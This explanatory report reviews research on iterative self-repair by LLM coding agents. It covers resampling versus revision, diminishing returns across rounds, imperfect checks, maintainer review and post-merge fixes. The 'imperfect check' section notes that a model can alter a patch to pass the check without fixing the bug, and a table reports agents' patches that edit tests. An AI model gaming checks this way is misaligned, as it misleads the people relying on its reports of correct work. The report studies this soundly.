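The last column explains most of the result. With a $5 limit, Codex ran out of money on about 14 tasks. It stopped by itself on the other 199, so a higher limit wouldn't have changed those runs. If the five extra solutions came from those 14 tasks, the extra money helped in about a third of the cases where it could have. At $25, no agent ran out of money on more than 1.4% of tasks.

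The experiment therefore shows that lack of money wasn't holding these agents back. Further refinement rounds might still have helped, because most of the failed runs never had one after the agent declared its patch finished. An agent needs a reason to start another round, such as a check that rejects its patch. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, a message saying only that verification had failed prompted useful repairs. But PatchBench has 67 tasks that none of the eleven agents solved, and a bare rejection may do little for those.

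A dollar limit can't be converted into a number of rounds. The money also pays for reading files, searching and running commands, and an agent may spend most of it before its first edit. Later steps tend to cost more than early ones, because the model may have to process a history that grows with every step. A cheap model also gets more steps for the same money than an expensive one. Comparing two models at $5 each therefore measures something different from comparing them at five rounds each, and may rank them differently.

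### Revising a patch or asking for a new one

A fairer test of refinement compares it with spending the same money on new, independent patches. Many studies compare it only with a single attempt, so they credit the feedback with gains that would have come from trying again.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of repair with writing the same number of independent programs. On APPS, a set of programming-contest and interview problems, GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, for up to 20 programs in all. The pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of the same number of independent programs. Varied first attempts helped more than repeated repairs of the same ones.

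They also replaced GPT-4's explanations of its errors with ones from human programmers, which raised the share of repaired programs that passed from 33.3% to 52.6%. Better feedback would therefore have made refinement much more worthwhile.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the effect of the feedback from the effect of the extra attempt by adding a placebo. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, and the tasks were 378 short Python problems. After a failed first attempt, each model had up to eight retries in one of several conditions. With resampling, it saw only the original task. With the placebo, it also saw its failed program and a bare notice that the program was wrong. With feedback, it saw the failed program, the failing input, and the expected and actual output:

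| Model size | First attempt | Resampling | Placebo | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

For the smallest model, feedback appears to add 12.2 points over the first attempt, but resampling added 18.3 points with about half the output tokens. The experiment detected no advantage for real test output over the placebo. The loss from showing a model its failed program shrank as the models got better, and at 7 billion parameters the remaining gap could be due to chance. Feedback did not outperform the alternatives even though it came from the grading tests, which should have favoured it.

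Arimbur's comparison fits this trend. With five attempts per problem on HumanEval, resampling solved more problems than repair for Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% vs. 76.8%). Repair solved more for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% vs. 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% vs. 86.0%), and the two methods tied for Qwen3 32B. The gap for the 70B model is only four problems. The repair runs also had randomness turned off, while the resampling runs had it turned up, so that setting may explain part of the difference.

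Arimbur reports that repair always used fewer tokens than resampling, for example 102,000 against 223,000 for Qwen3. This seems to contradict Verma, but the accounting differs. Arimbur's resampling arm apparently wrote five programs for every problem, even when the first one passed, while the repair arm stopped once a program passed. At about 270 tokens per program, resampling with the same stopping rule would have used roughly 60,000 tokens, less than repair.

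None of this settles the question for agents on real repositories. In an experiment on 55 SWE-bench Lite issues, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave the model nothing, its previous patch, or its previous patch and the tests that still failed before each new round. They found no statistically significant difference, but their test had only an 11% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. They would have needed seven to nine times as many issues to detect it reliably.

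Repositories also make a new start more expensive, because the agent has to explore the project again. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, measured this cost on 147,002 recorded runs by open models such as Qwen3-Coder. They simulated a rule that stopped a run after 20,000 tokens if a predictor gave it a below-average chance of success. Another recorded run on the same issue then took its place, with a limit of 75,000 tokens for both runs together:

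| Harness and model | Left to continue | Restarted by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% |

Continuing solved more issues at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of model, harness, token limit and stopping rule. The predictor could partly distinguish hard issues from easy ones, but among runs on the same issue it identified the successful ones no better than chance, so it stopped many that would have succeeded. The result is a good argument against abandoning an agent halfway, but it offers little guidance on what to do after a patch has failed.

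*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a compromise that also stops runs that look likely to fail, but gives the new attempt the old one's edits as an optional, unverified patch, without the conversation that led to them. Srinivasan and colleagues report that this raised the share of issues that Qwen3.6-27B solved from 66.6% to 71.8%, in a setting that tolerated many false alarms. A restart without the old edits reached only 66.8%. Chance differences between runs make the size of the gain uncertain. Still, keeping the code and dropping the conversation may preserve useful work without tying the model to the reasoning that failed.

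## Why later rounds add less

Nearly all the curves in the previous section flattened after a few rounds. This flattening has at least five possible causes, so it doesn't by itself show that models get worse at fixing a bug the longer they work on it. The easy bugs may already be fixed, the remaining errors may be of a harder kind, the feedback may contain nothing new, the model may be stuck on its first idea, or some rounds may break code that worked. The remedy depends on the cause. Starting a new conversation can help a model that is stuck on a bad idea, but it won't help with a bug that the model can't fix.

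### Easy bugs leave first

Suppose a model fixes a particular bug with probability *p* in every round, however many rounds have already failed. After *k* rounds the bug remains with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* differs from bug to bug, the share of all bugs solved after *k* rounds is

$$1 - E\left[(1-p)^k\right]$$

where *E* stands for the average over the bugs. Take an invented set in which 60% of the bugs have a *p* of 0.7, 20% have a *p* of 0.2, and the other 20% are beyond the model, with a *p* of 0. In this and the other invented examples below, round 1 is the first attempt:

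| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 46.0 | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Share solved so far | 46.0% | 61.8% | 68.1% | 71.3% |
| Repair rate | 46% | 29% | 17% | 10% |

The share of bugs solved approaches 80% but can't exceed it. The repair rate falls by more than three quarters because the bugs left in later rounds are harder, even though the model never gets worse at fixing any given bug. After round 4, about 70% of the remaining bugs are ones the model can never fix, and fewer than 2% are easy.

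The gains shrink even if every bug can be fixed. If the chance *p* of fixing a bug in a given round is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across bugs, the unsolved share after *k* rounds is 1/(*k* + 1), so the first four rounds add 50, 16.7, 8.3 and 5 percentage points. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect in independent attempts at maths problems and at getting chatbots past their safety rules. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. The average of that chance over many problems can shrink much more slowly, because a few problems with a tiny chance of success come to make up most of the unsolved ones.

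*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) reports an experiment that can be used to estimate the size of the effect for programming. Three small code models each wrote eight independent programs for each of 529 Python exercises. In 512 of the 1,587 pairs of model and exercise, none of the eight passed the visible tests. If every pair had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 13% per program, and four more programs would solve about 43% of the failed pairs. In a sample of 290 failed pairs, four more programs solved only 14%. The prompts for these programs included no earlier code or error messages, so most of the drop must come from the mix of easy and hard pairs.

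Agents' work on real projects shows the same spread. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 five times on SWE-bench Verified, it solved about half the tasks in every run and about a quarter in none.

A suitable mix of easy and hard bugs can reproduce almost any flattening curve, so a curve can't confirm this explanation. To test it, researchers would have to estimate *p* for each bug from many independent attempts, predict the curve, and compare the prediction with what happens when the model revises its own patches. If revision does worse than predicted, one of the other causes is also contributing.

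### Harder kinds of error

Some error messages show almost exactly what to fix. If a Python program stops because the name `totl` is not defined, the message includes the misspelt word, but if a test expects 18 and gets 20, the model has to work out which step went wrong. Arimbur sorted failures on HumanEval by error type. The seven models repaired about 77% of undefined names, 66% of syntax errors and 45% of failed assertions (assertions are the test lines that compare a result with the expected one). Failed assertions were the most common failure for every model.

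These shares probably include repairs from any of the four repair rounds, since the models together repaired 119 of their 229 failed first attempts, or 52%. If the models repair undefined-name errors first, failed assertions make up more of the remaining failures, and the repair rate falls.

It can't fall far for this reason alone, though. Suppose half the failures were undefined names and half were failed assertions, and each type had a constant chance of repair per round that added up to 77% or 45% over four rounds. Those chances would be 31% and 14%, and the overall repair rate would fall only from 22% in the first repair round to 20% in the fourth. Adding up Arimbur's counts for the seven models gives a far steeper drop:

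| | Repair round 1 | Repair round 2 | Repair round 3 | Repair round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved before the round | 229 | 151 | 130 | 114 |
| Solved in the round | 78 | 21 | 16 | 4 |
| Repair rate | 34% | 14% | 12% | 4% |

The type of error may also be a rough sign of how hard the problem is, not a separate cause. If so, the shift toward harder errors is one result of the models fixing easy bugs first. On MBPP, whose problems are shorter, the models repaired about 63% of failed assertions.

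Errors also change type as a model works. On one problem, Llama 4 Maverick produced a failed assertion, then an undefined name, then two more failed assertions, and then a program that never finished. Fixing a misspelt name can expose a wrong formula in code that had not run before.

To isolate the effect of error type, researchers would have to reclassify the failures in every round. If models repaired the same share of failed assertions in round 4 as in round 1, the changing mix of error types would explain the decline. Arimbur's rates combine the rounds, so researchers can't use them to test this.

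### Feedback with nothing new

A loop usually runs the same tests on a slightly changed program, so it often sends back the same message. In one condition of İşcan's experiment, each round gave the model up to six tests that its best program so far had failed. For 250 of the 290 pairs, the list was identical in all four rounds. There was little reason to expect a model that couldn't use the list in the first round to do better in the fourth.

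To compare kinds of feedback, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeedbackEval*, gave five models 572 faulty Python functions to repair. Some were short exercises, others came from larger projects, and 178 were SWE-bench Verified tasks whose fix lies in a single function. The models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the average share that they repaired. The last three columns cover only the SWE-bench tasks, in a separate run in which the model received new feedback of the same kind after each round:

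| Feedback | All tasks, one round | SWE-bench tasks, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test output | 57.9% | 50.3% | 55.2% | 56.8% |
| Only a notice that the code is wrong | 53.1% | 44.8% | 47.8% | 49.4% |
| Compiler-style messages from a linter | 49.2% | 37.7% | 41.1% | 41.7% |
| Review by a model without the solution | 48.8% | 39.5% | 42.1% | 43.4% |
| Review by a model with the solution | 62.9% | 60.5% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
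| All of these except the review without the solution | 63.6% | 57.5% | 64.1% | 66.8% |

Test output beat the bare notice by less than 5 points overall, so the models could make most of these repairs without any information about what had failed. Linter messages did worse than the bare notice. In one task, a function call passed too many arguments. The test output identified that call, and the model removed the extra argument. When the linter flagged unused arguments instead, the model cleaned those up and left the faulty call unchanged.

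A lack of new information doesn't seem to be the main reason the curve flattens, because a reviewer that had the solution kept it rising for only one more round. In round 2, the models repaired 14% of the remaining SWE-bench tasks with that reviewer's help, 10% with test output and 5% with the bare notice. In round 3, all three rates were between 3% and 4%. Dai and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the round 3 figures are rough. The reviews came from GPT-4o-mini, a weak model that may have repeated its advice. Still, better feedback seems to raise the repair rate in round 2 without changing where the curve flattens.

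İşcan's experiment included a placebo to show whether the content of the feedback matters at all. Each condition gave a model four more programs for each of the 290 failed pairs. A pair counted as solved if one program passed both the visible tests and a larger hidden set:

| What the model saw besides the task | Pairs solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| An instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 23 |
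| Its failed program, the same instruction and the failed tests | 26 |
| The failed tests only | 15 |
| Its failed program, the same instruction and generic advice (the placebo) | 11 |
| Its failed program and the same instruction | 8 |

The failed tests beat the placebo by 26 pairs to 11, but they only offset the harm from showing the model its failed program, and the result was no better than resampling. With its program and the failed tests in view, the model solved 17 of its 26 pairs in the first two rounds, compared with 8 of 26 for resampling. This pattern is consistent with the model soon getting all it can from that feedback, although the counts are small.

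The benefit of the test results is uncertain. In a second sample of 60 pairs, three were solved with the placebo but not the test results, and one with the test results but not the placebo. In a follow-up, İşcan's *Form, Not Content?* (2026), prompts with learned error patterns led to a program that passed the visible tests for 10 of 40 hard pairs, and placebo prompts did so for 12. İşcan stresses that neither result proves the conditions equivalent. The models in both experiments have only 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and in Verma's experiment, seeing their failed program hurt larger models less.

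Retries may help partly because they give the model general guidance it could have had at the start. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested this on programs that control robots. With a fixed text for the task, the model recovered from 87.8% of failures within five retries. Giving the model the retry prompt from the beginning raised its first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%.

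Researchers could test this explanation by holding back some failing tests until round 3. If the repair rate jumped when the new tests arrived, the model had lacked information in the earlier rounds. If the rate stayed low, the remaining bugs were too hard or the model was stuck.

### Attachment to a first attempt

A model revising a patch has that patch in its prompt and may stay close to it in the next attempt. In İşcan's experiment, the instruction to write a different solution led to 23 solved pairs when the failed program was left out of the prompt and 8 when it was included. İşcan suggests that the failed program works as an anchor, as a first number does when people estimate a quantity. The longer prompt may also have distracted these small models, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

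Agents behave similarly with code they didn't write. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), agents started either from a clean copy of a project or from an earlier agent's unfinished work. Agents that started clean passed 73% to 88% of the tests that the earlier work had failed, but those that continued the earlier work passed only 14% to 48%. In most failed continuations, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start.

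The clearest sign that agents continuing earlier work kept to the earlier plan was that they rarely changed files that the correct solution changes but the earlier agent had left alone. Agents changed these files in 41% to 48% of clean runs but only 7% to 15% of continuations, even though they had opened them in 38% to 64% of continuations.

A wrong diagnosis can also use up most of a run. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line agents, found that 82% of failed runs continued well past the point where they could still recover. Repeatedly fixing the wrong cause accounted for 39% of all wasted work.

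Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tried to predict when a model should give up on a conversation and start again. They let 18 models make up to six attempts at each HumanEval problem and fitted an exponential curve to the effectiveness of each attempt:

$$E(t) = E_0\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here *t* is the number of repair rounds so far, *E*₀ is the success rate of the first attempt and *λ* is the speed of the decline. Effectiveness falls by half every ln 2 / *λ* rounds. The published fits match the final scores if effectiveness is the repair rate, meaning the share of remaining problems that an attempt solves. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a *λ* of 1.33, a half-life of about half a round, and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B had a *λ* of 0.47, a half-life of about one and a half rounds. The fit was poor for three models, including a GPT-4 version, and impossible for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved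 every problem within about two attempts.

Repair rates can decline exponentially even when a model's debugging ability stays the same. The invented bugs at the start of this section have repair rates of 46%, 29%, 17% and 10%. An exponential curve with a *λ* of about 0.5 fits these rates almost perfectly, although the model's ability never changes in that example. A good exponential fit therefore doesn't show that a model lost debugging ability, which is how Adnan and Kuhn describe the decline.

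Their experiment with fresh starts is better evidence. They erased the conversation at the point where the curve predicted a 50% or an 80% loss, gave the model only the original problem, and kept the total at six attempts. These are five of the nine models:

| Model | No restart | Restart at 50% loss | Restart at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
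| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

A restart raised the score in 16 of the 18 comparisons and slightly lowered it in the other two, which used Codestral and Devstral. Several of the gains are only one problem out of 164, and the paper reports no repeated runs, but the large gains for the weaker models are hard to explain by chance. If later rounds added less only because the easy bugs had already been fixed, a restart would have made no difference.

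*Escalate on Failure* (2026) isolates the conversation more cleanly. A model made four quick tries at each programming exercise, then switched to a slower mode in which it reasons at length before answering, for up to four more. Some runs kept the old conversation at the switch, and others started a new one with a short note about the earlier attempts:

| At the switch | Exercises still unsolved | Solved afterwards |
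|---|---|---|
| New conversation, run 1 | 24 | 21 |
| New conversation, run 2 | 23 | 17 |
| Old conversation, run 1 | 24 | 15 |
| Old conversation, run 2 | 26 | 16 |
| Old conversation, run 3 | 24 | 16 |

Both new-conversation runs did better than all three old-conversation runs. But the two new-conversation runs were about 14 points apart, twice the gap between the weaker one and the best old-conversation run, so the advantage could be much smaller than it looks. The evidence was weaker when the switch came after two quick tries, and the old conversation did better in one of the four comparisons.

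A fresh start can do harm on real projects, as it did in the simulations by Srinivasan and colleagues, but those restarts came before any patch had failed. None of these experiments settles what to do on a real project after two or three rejected patches.

Researchers could test whether later rounds add less because the remaining bugs are harder or because the existing conversation hinders the model. They would take the bugs that remain after three failed rounds and randomly assign each to continued revision or to a new conversation with the same budget. Equal results would point to the bugs, while better results from the new conversations would point to the existing conversation.

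### Rounds that break working code

A round can also turn correct code into incorrect code. Let *q*(*t*) be the share of programs that are correct after round *t*, *a* the repair rate and *b* the damage rate. A correct program stays correct with probability 1 − *b*, and an incorrect one becomes correct with probability *a*, so

$$q(t+1) = q(t)\,(1-b) + \bigl(1-q(t)\bigr)\,a$$

The share stops changing when repairs and damage balance, which means *qb* = (1 − *q*)*a*. Solving for *q* gives a long-run share of *a*/(*a* + *b*). In each round, the distance from that share shrinks to 1 − *a* − *b* times its previous size.

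If each round repairs 30% of the incorrect programs and breaks 10% of the correct ones, the share of correct programs approaches 75%. A set that starts at 40% correct rises to 54%, 62% and 67% over three rounds, with smaller gains each time even though neither rate changes. A set that starts at 90% correct falls to 84%, 80% and 78%. At these rates, another round helps only if fewer than 75% of the programs are already correct.

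Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured both rates in a loop without tests. They took 20 programming-contest problems and 40 C++ programs that people had submitted for each, some correct and some not. In each round, the model saw only the current program and an instruction to fix any bugs. It didn't see the problem, the test results or its own earlier edits. In one version it rewrote the whole file, and in the other it replaced one passage at a time. These are the rates with randomness set to zero, with the long-run share that the formula gives:

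| Model and style of edit | Programs at the start | Repair rate | Damage rate | *a*/(*a* + *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one passage | Correct | 6.2% | 29.3% | 17% |
| | Incorrect | 2.3% | 26.1% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | Correct | 4.0% | 16.5% | 20% |
| | Incorrect | 10.1% | 7.3% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, one passage | Correct | 4.1% | 42.4% | 9% |
| | Incorrect | 0.4% | 44.0% | 1% |
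| Qwen2.5 7B, whole file | Correct | 1.6% | 9.9% | 14% |
| | Incorrect | 1.9% | 6.3% | 23% |

The damage rate was higher than the repair rate in seven of the eight rows. But the last column shows that the formula is too simple. If the rates were constant, the starting programs should not affect the long-run share, yet Gemini's whole-file edits lead to 20% from one starting point and 58% from the other. The rates depend on the code as well as the model. For example, a correct program that a model has broken may be harder to repair than a program with an ordinary human mistake. The formula shows which way a loop is drifting, but it can't predict where it will end up.

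Some loops never settled. With randomness at zero, the same program always receives the same edit, so a loop that returns to an earlier version will repeat forever. In one program, Gemini changed a length from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, although its explanation said that `l` is the position of the last letter and that the length should be `l - k + 1`. In the next round, it changed the length back, although its explanation now said that `l` can stop before the last letter and that `l - k + 1` was wrong. Such cycles were more common and longer when the model replaced one passage at a time. Some alternated between a correct and an incorrect version, so the result depended on the round in which the loop stopped.

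A model's tendency to edit code seems partly separate from its skill at fixing it. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside Qwen that tracks whether the model classifies a program as buggy. When they suppressed it, the model stopped editing, so it left every correct program intact but repaired none of the incorrect ones.

Both models are small, the programs are about 40 lines long, and an agent on a real project normally has tests and a bug report. A stronger agent can have a far lower damage rate. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, two models' correct code still passed after about 98% of unnecessary repair rounds. With a damage rate of 2% and a repair rate of 30%, the long-run share of correct programs would be 94%.

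Damage to working code can't explain most of the published curves, because those loops stop as soon as a program passes. To measure the damage, researchers would have to keep the loop running after the code passes and record the share of programs that are correct in each round. If that share falls while the number of problems solved at least once keeps rising, the rounds are breaking correct programs.

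### An imperfect check

Some wrong patches pass the check, although we have so far counted every patch that passes as correct. Each extra round adds another chance for a wrong patch to pass.

Suppose a model fixes 80% of bugs with probability 0.7 per round and can never fix the other 20%. The check accepts every correct patch and also a fifth of the wrong ones. That is about the rate at which AutoPatchBench's comparison accepted wrong patches, 7 of 39. The loop stops when the check accepts a patch, so a bug with a wrong but accepted patch gets no further rounds. For 1,000 bugs:

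| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches accepted | 560 | 134 | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong patches accepted | 88 | 44 | 28 | 21 |
| Share of accepted patches that are correct | 86% | 76% | 53% | 27% |

The check is equally strict in every round, but a pass becomes less reliable because fewer of the model's patches are correct. By round 4, the model has fixed nearly all the bugs it can fix, and most of the patches it submits are wrong attempts at bugs it can't fix. The pass rate still rises in every round, from 65% after round 1 to 92% after round 4, but only 73% of the bugs have a correct patch.

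İşcan found something similar on real exercises. For the 290 pairs that had already failed eight times, resampling produced a program that passed the visible tests for 42 pairs, but only 26 of those 42 had a program that also passed the hidden tests.

The example may even overstate how much late rounds add. It assumes that the check accepts the same share of wrong patches in every round, but a model given the reason its patch failed can change the patch to pass the check without fixing the bug. The chance that a wrong patch passes could then rise from round to round.

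### When to stop

The number of rounds worth running depends on how much harm a wrong patch does. In the invented example, round 4 adds 8 correct patches and 21 wrong ones. Ignoring computing costs, that round is worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct patch is more than 2.7 times the harm of a wrong one. The threshold is 0.3 in round 2 and 0.9 in round 3. A team whose engineers read every patch may find the fourth round worthwhile, because a wrong patch wastes only a few minutes of their time. A system that installs security fixes without review should stop much earlier.

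A stricter check can help more than another round. If the check in the example accepted 5% of wrong patches, the share of accepted patches that are correct would be 96%, 93%, 82% and 59% in the four rounds. Teams can also record which round each patch passed in and send the late ones to a more thorough check or an experienced reviewer.

Repetition is a better guide than the number of rounds to whether a loop is still making progress. If the model returns to code it has already tried, or two different patches produce the same test failures with the same messages, another round of the same kind is unlikely to help. The harness can detect both cases without a model by comparing the code and test output with those of earlier rounds. It can then supply something new, such as another failing input or a different model, or start a new conversation. If each round uncovers a new error, as happens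 when a build stops at the first of several faults, the loop is making progress and is worth continuing.

Once a patch has passed a good check, asking the model to look for more bugs is risky unless there is new evidence of a bug. The models in Wang-Lin and colleagues' study nearly always found something to change, and even the much stronger models Wynter tested edited most of the pull requests that had no defect.

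Length is a poor reason to stop a run. Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, but hard tasks cause both long runs and failures. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared runs on the same task, using 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, and found that successful runs were about 10% longer than failed ones, which averaged 39.6 steps. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to solve fewer tasks. The stronger agents spent over a third of their steps checking their work, compared with 12% to 19% for the weaker ones.

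## What happens to agents' patches in real projects

An agent can stop refining a patch when every check passes, but maintainers can still reject the patch for reasons that no test covers. If they merge it, they may have to repair it weeks later. Few benchmarks record these rejections or later repairs.

### Maintainers read patches that passed the tests

For its study of SWE-bench Verified, METR recruited four active maintainers of three Python projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written by agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents ran five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each patch.

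The reviewers accepted between a third and a half of the agent patches that had passed. METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged at the time, and they accepted only about 68%. METR therefore divides each agent's merge rate by 68%, so an agent with a merge rate of 34% scores 50%. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly lie between 54% and 80%, which would put that agent's score between 43% and 63%.

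The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the maintainers' review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected patches had passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably poorer code than the Claude models of its time.

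Failing the tests was a more reliable signal than passing them. The maintainers read 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. The sample is small, and OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests that the tests reject good patches more often when the agent is strong.

In 2025, METR made a smaller comparison with 18 tasks and one model, and its own staff reviewed the code. Those tasks were much larger, with human patches averaging over 500 changed lines, against about 17 in the 2026 sample. The two studies therefore can't show a trend.

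The 2026 study probably understates what agents could do with a reviewer's help, because each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the quality problems. The maintainers ignored missing tests, though, which worked in the agents' favor. Engineers at companies also reject many of the patches that agents submit, as those at Meta did.

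### Patches longer than the developers' own

Verbosity, one of the maintainers' complaints, is easy to measure. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, compared the patches of 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' patches for the same tasks. They counted only tasks that the system had solved. For each one they divided the number of lines the system added or removed by the developers' number, and then averaged the ratios. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did. The median system changed 122% more, or about 2.2 times as many, and its patches also left the code with more branches. These are six of the systems:

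| System and model | Tasks solved (of 500) | Extra changed lines | Solved tasks in which the patch also edits tests or leaves test scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 254 | 18% | 0 |
| Lingxi, Claude 4 Sonnet | 373 | 82% | 0 |
| Trae, several models | 376 | 98% | 0 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 359 | 127% | 6 |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 333 | 691% | 43 |
| Zai, GLM 4.6 | 341 | 15,143% | 320 |

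The largest figures are mostly due to clutter. Zai's patches contained tests or leftover scripts for reproducing the bug in 320 of its 341 solved tasks. Some of those lines may be useful, since a maintainer would want a good regression test. The average also gives great weight to tiny fixes. Changing eight lines where the developers changed two counts as a 300% increase, while changing 106 where they changed 100 counts as 6%.

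Systems that revise their patches over several rounds wrote 406% extra lines on average, compared with 96% for the rest. This could happen if a model adds a guard in each round without removing the previous one. But the systems differ in many other ways, and the statistical effect is small, so the rounds may not be the cause. Systems whose prompts asked for a minimal patch did no better (209% extra) than those whose prompts didn't mention size (191%).

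Shortening patches after they were written worked better. Luo and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters, on pairs of long and short patches for the same bug. Their tool, RECAP, uses this model to write a more concise version of a finished patch, given the bug report and the relevant code. Across four repair systems, it cut the extra lines from 242% to 4%. The number of solved tasks stayed the same or rose in nearly every setting, and SWE-agent solved 24 more. The researchers also tried the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only a prompt. It shortened the patches too, but each system then solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks.

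"Solved" here still means that the patch passed the benchmark's tests. Nobody asked maintainers whether they would merge more of the shorter patches, though they seem likely to, given how often METR's reviewers objected to code quality.

### Fixes after the merge

A merge is weak evidence that a patch is correct, particularly when an agent wrote it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites earlier work that found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. To study what happens after a merge, the paper compares 6,774 merged pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) with 5,044 merged human pull requests from the same 891 popular GitHub projects. The agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and the human ones from the first half of 2025.

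A later pull request counted as a possible fix if it met four conditions:

1. The project merged it within 30 days of the original.
2. The dataset labels it as a fix.
3. It edits at least one of the same files.
4. At least one of those shared files is ordinary code, not something like a change log that nearly every pull request touches.

These conditions alone catch too many pairs, because people often fix something else in the same file. Two of the researchers labelled 50 pairs by hand, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest. One of the two rechecked a sample and agreed with the model on 54 of the 60 pairs it had called direct fixes. Of the agents' merges with a full 30 days of history, 22.9% had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one.

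The comparison with people uses a shorter period that both groups cover:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Later needed a confirmed fix | 74 | 95 |
| Share | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Odds | 74 to 1,938, or 0.038 | 95 to 3,968, or 0.024 |

The *odds* of an event are the number of cases in which it happened divided by the number in which it didn't. An *odds ratio* divides one group's odds by the other's, here 0.038 by 0.024, which gives about 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean the two groups had the same odds.

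That simple ratio could mislead if agents happened to work more in buggy projects. The researchers therefore compared agents and people within each of the 218 projects that had both, and combined the results with a standard formula:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\sum_i a_i d_i / n_i}{\sum_i b_i c_i / n_i}$$

In project *i*, *a* is the number of agents' merges that needed a fix and *b* the number that didn't, *c* and *d* are the same counts for people, and *n* is the total. The result was 1.62, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. Because fixes are rare, this is close to the ratio of the probabilities, 1.59. The absolute difference is a little over one extra fix per hundred merges.

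Even within a project, agents may get different kinds of task from people, and the researchers didn't match pull requests by difficulty. If people review agents' work more lightly, the ratio partly reflects that lighter review. Some developers who use agents may also merge a patch quickly and correct it later, whereas a person working alone would have corrected it first. And a bug gets a fix only if someone notices it. The shared period ends on 28 June 2025, which leaves only four of Cursor's merges and no confirmed fixes to Copilot's. The ratio of 1.62 therefore mostly describes Codex and Devin as they were in the first half of 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

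The agents did much of the repair work themselves. In the full data, agents opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to their own merges, people opened 27.4%, and other agents opened the rest. Of the agents' fixes whose authorship the researchers could measure, 76.4% contained only commits (saved sets of changes) by an agent. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to people's merges.

These figures show who wrote the fix but not who found the problem. "The same agent" means the same product, so a person may have noticed the bug and asked a new Codex session to repair it. The researchers looked for fixes only among the pull requests in their dataset, so the 69.6% is too high if the dataset contains a smaller share of people's pull requests than of agents'. Another study they cite followed 508 agent-generated files and found that people made 83.2% of all the commits.

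The number of commits in a pull request, which is visible before the merge, predicted whether it would need a fix later. Within a project, and with the number of files held equal, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. In the same model, having three commits instead of one raised the odds by about 70%. This fits the earlier argument that patches accepted after many rounds are wrong more often, though a hard task could cause both the extra commits and the later fix.

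Evidence on how long agents' code lasts is mixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study which found that people modify agents' code less often than human code, but that their changes to it are more often corrections. Rejection is an imperfect measure of quality, since another study they cite found that only 35.7% of agents' rejected pull requests were clear failures by the agent. One of the most common reasons for rejection was that someone else had already solved the issue.

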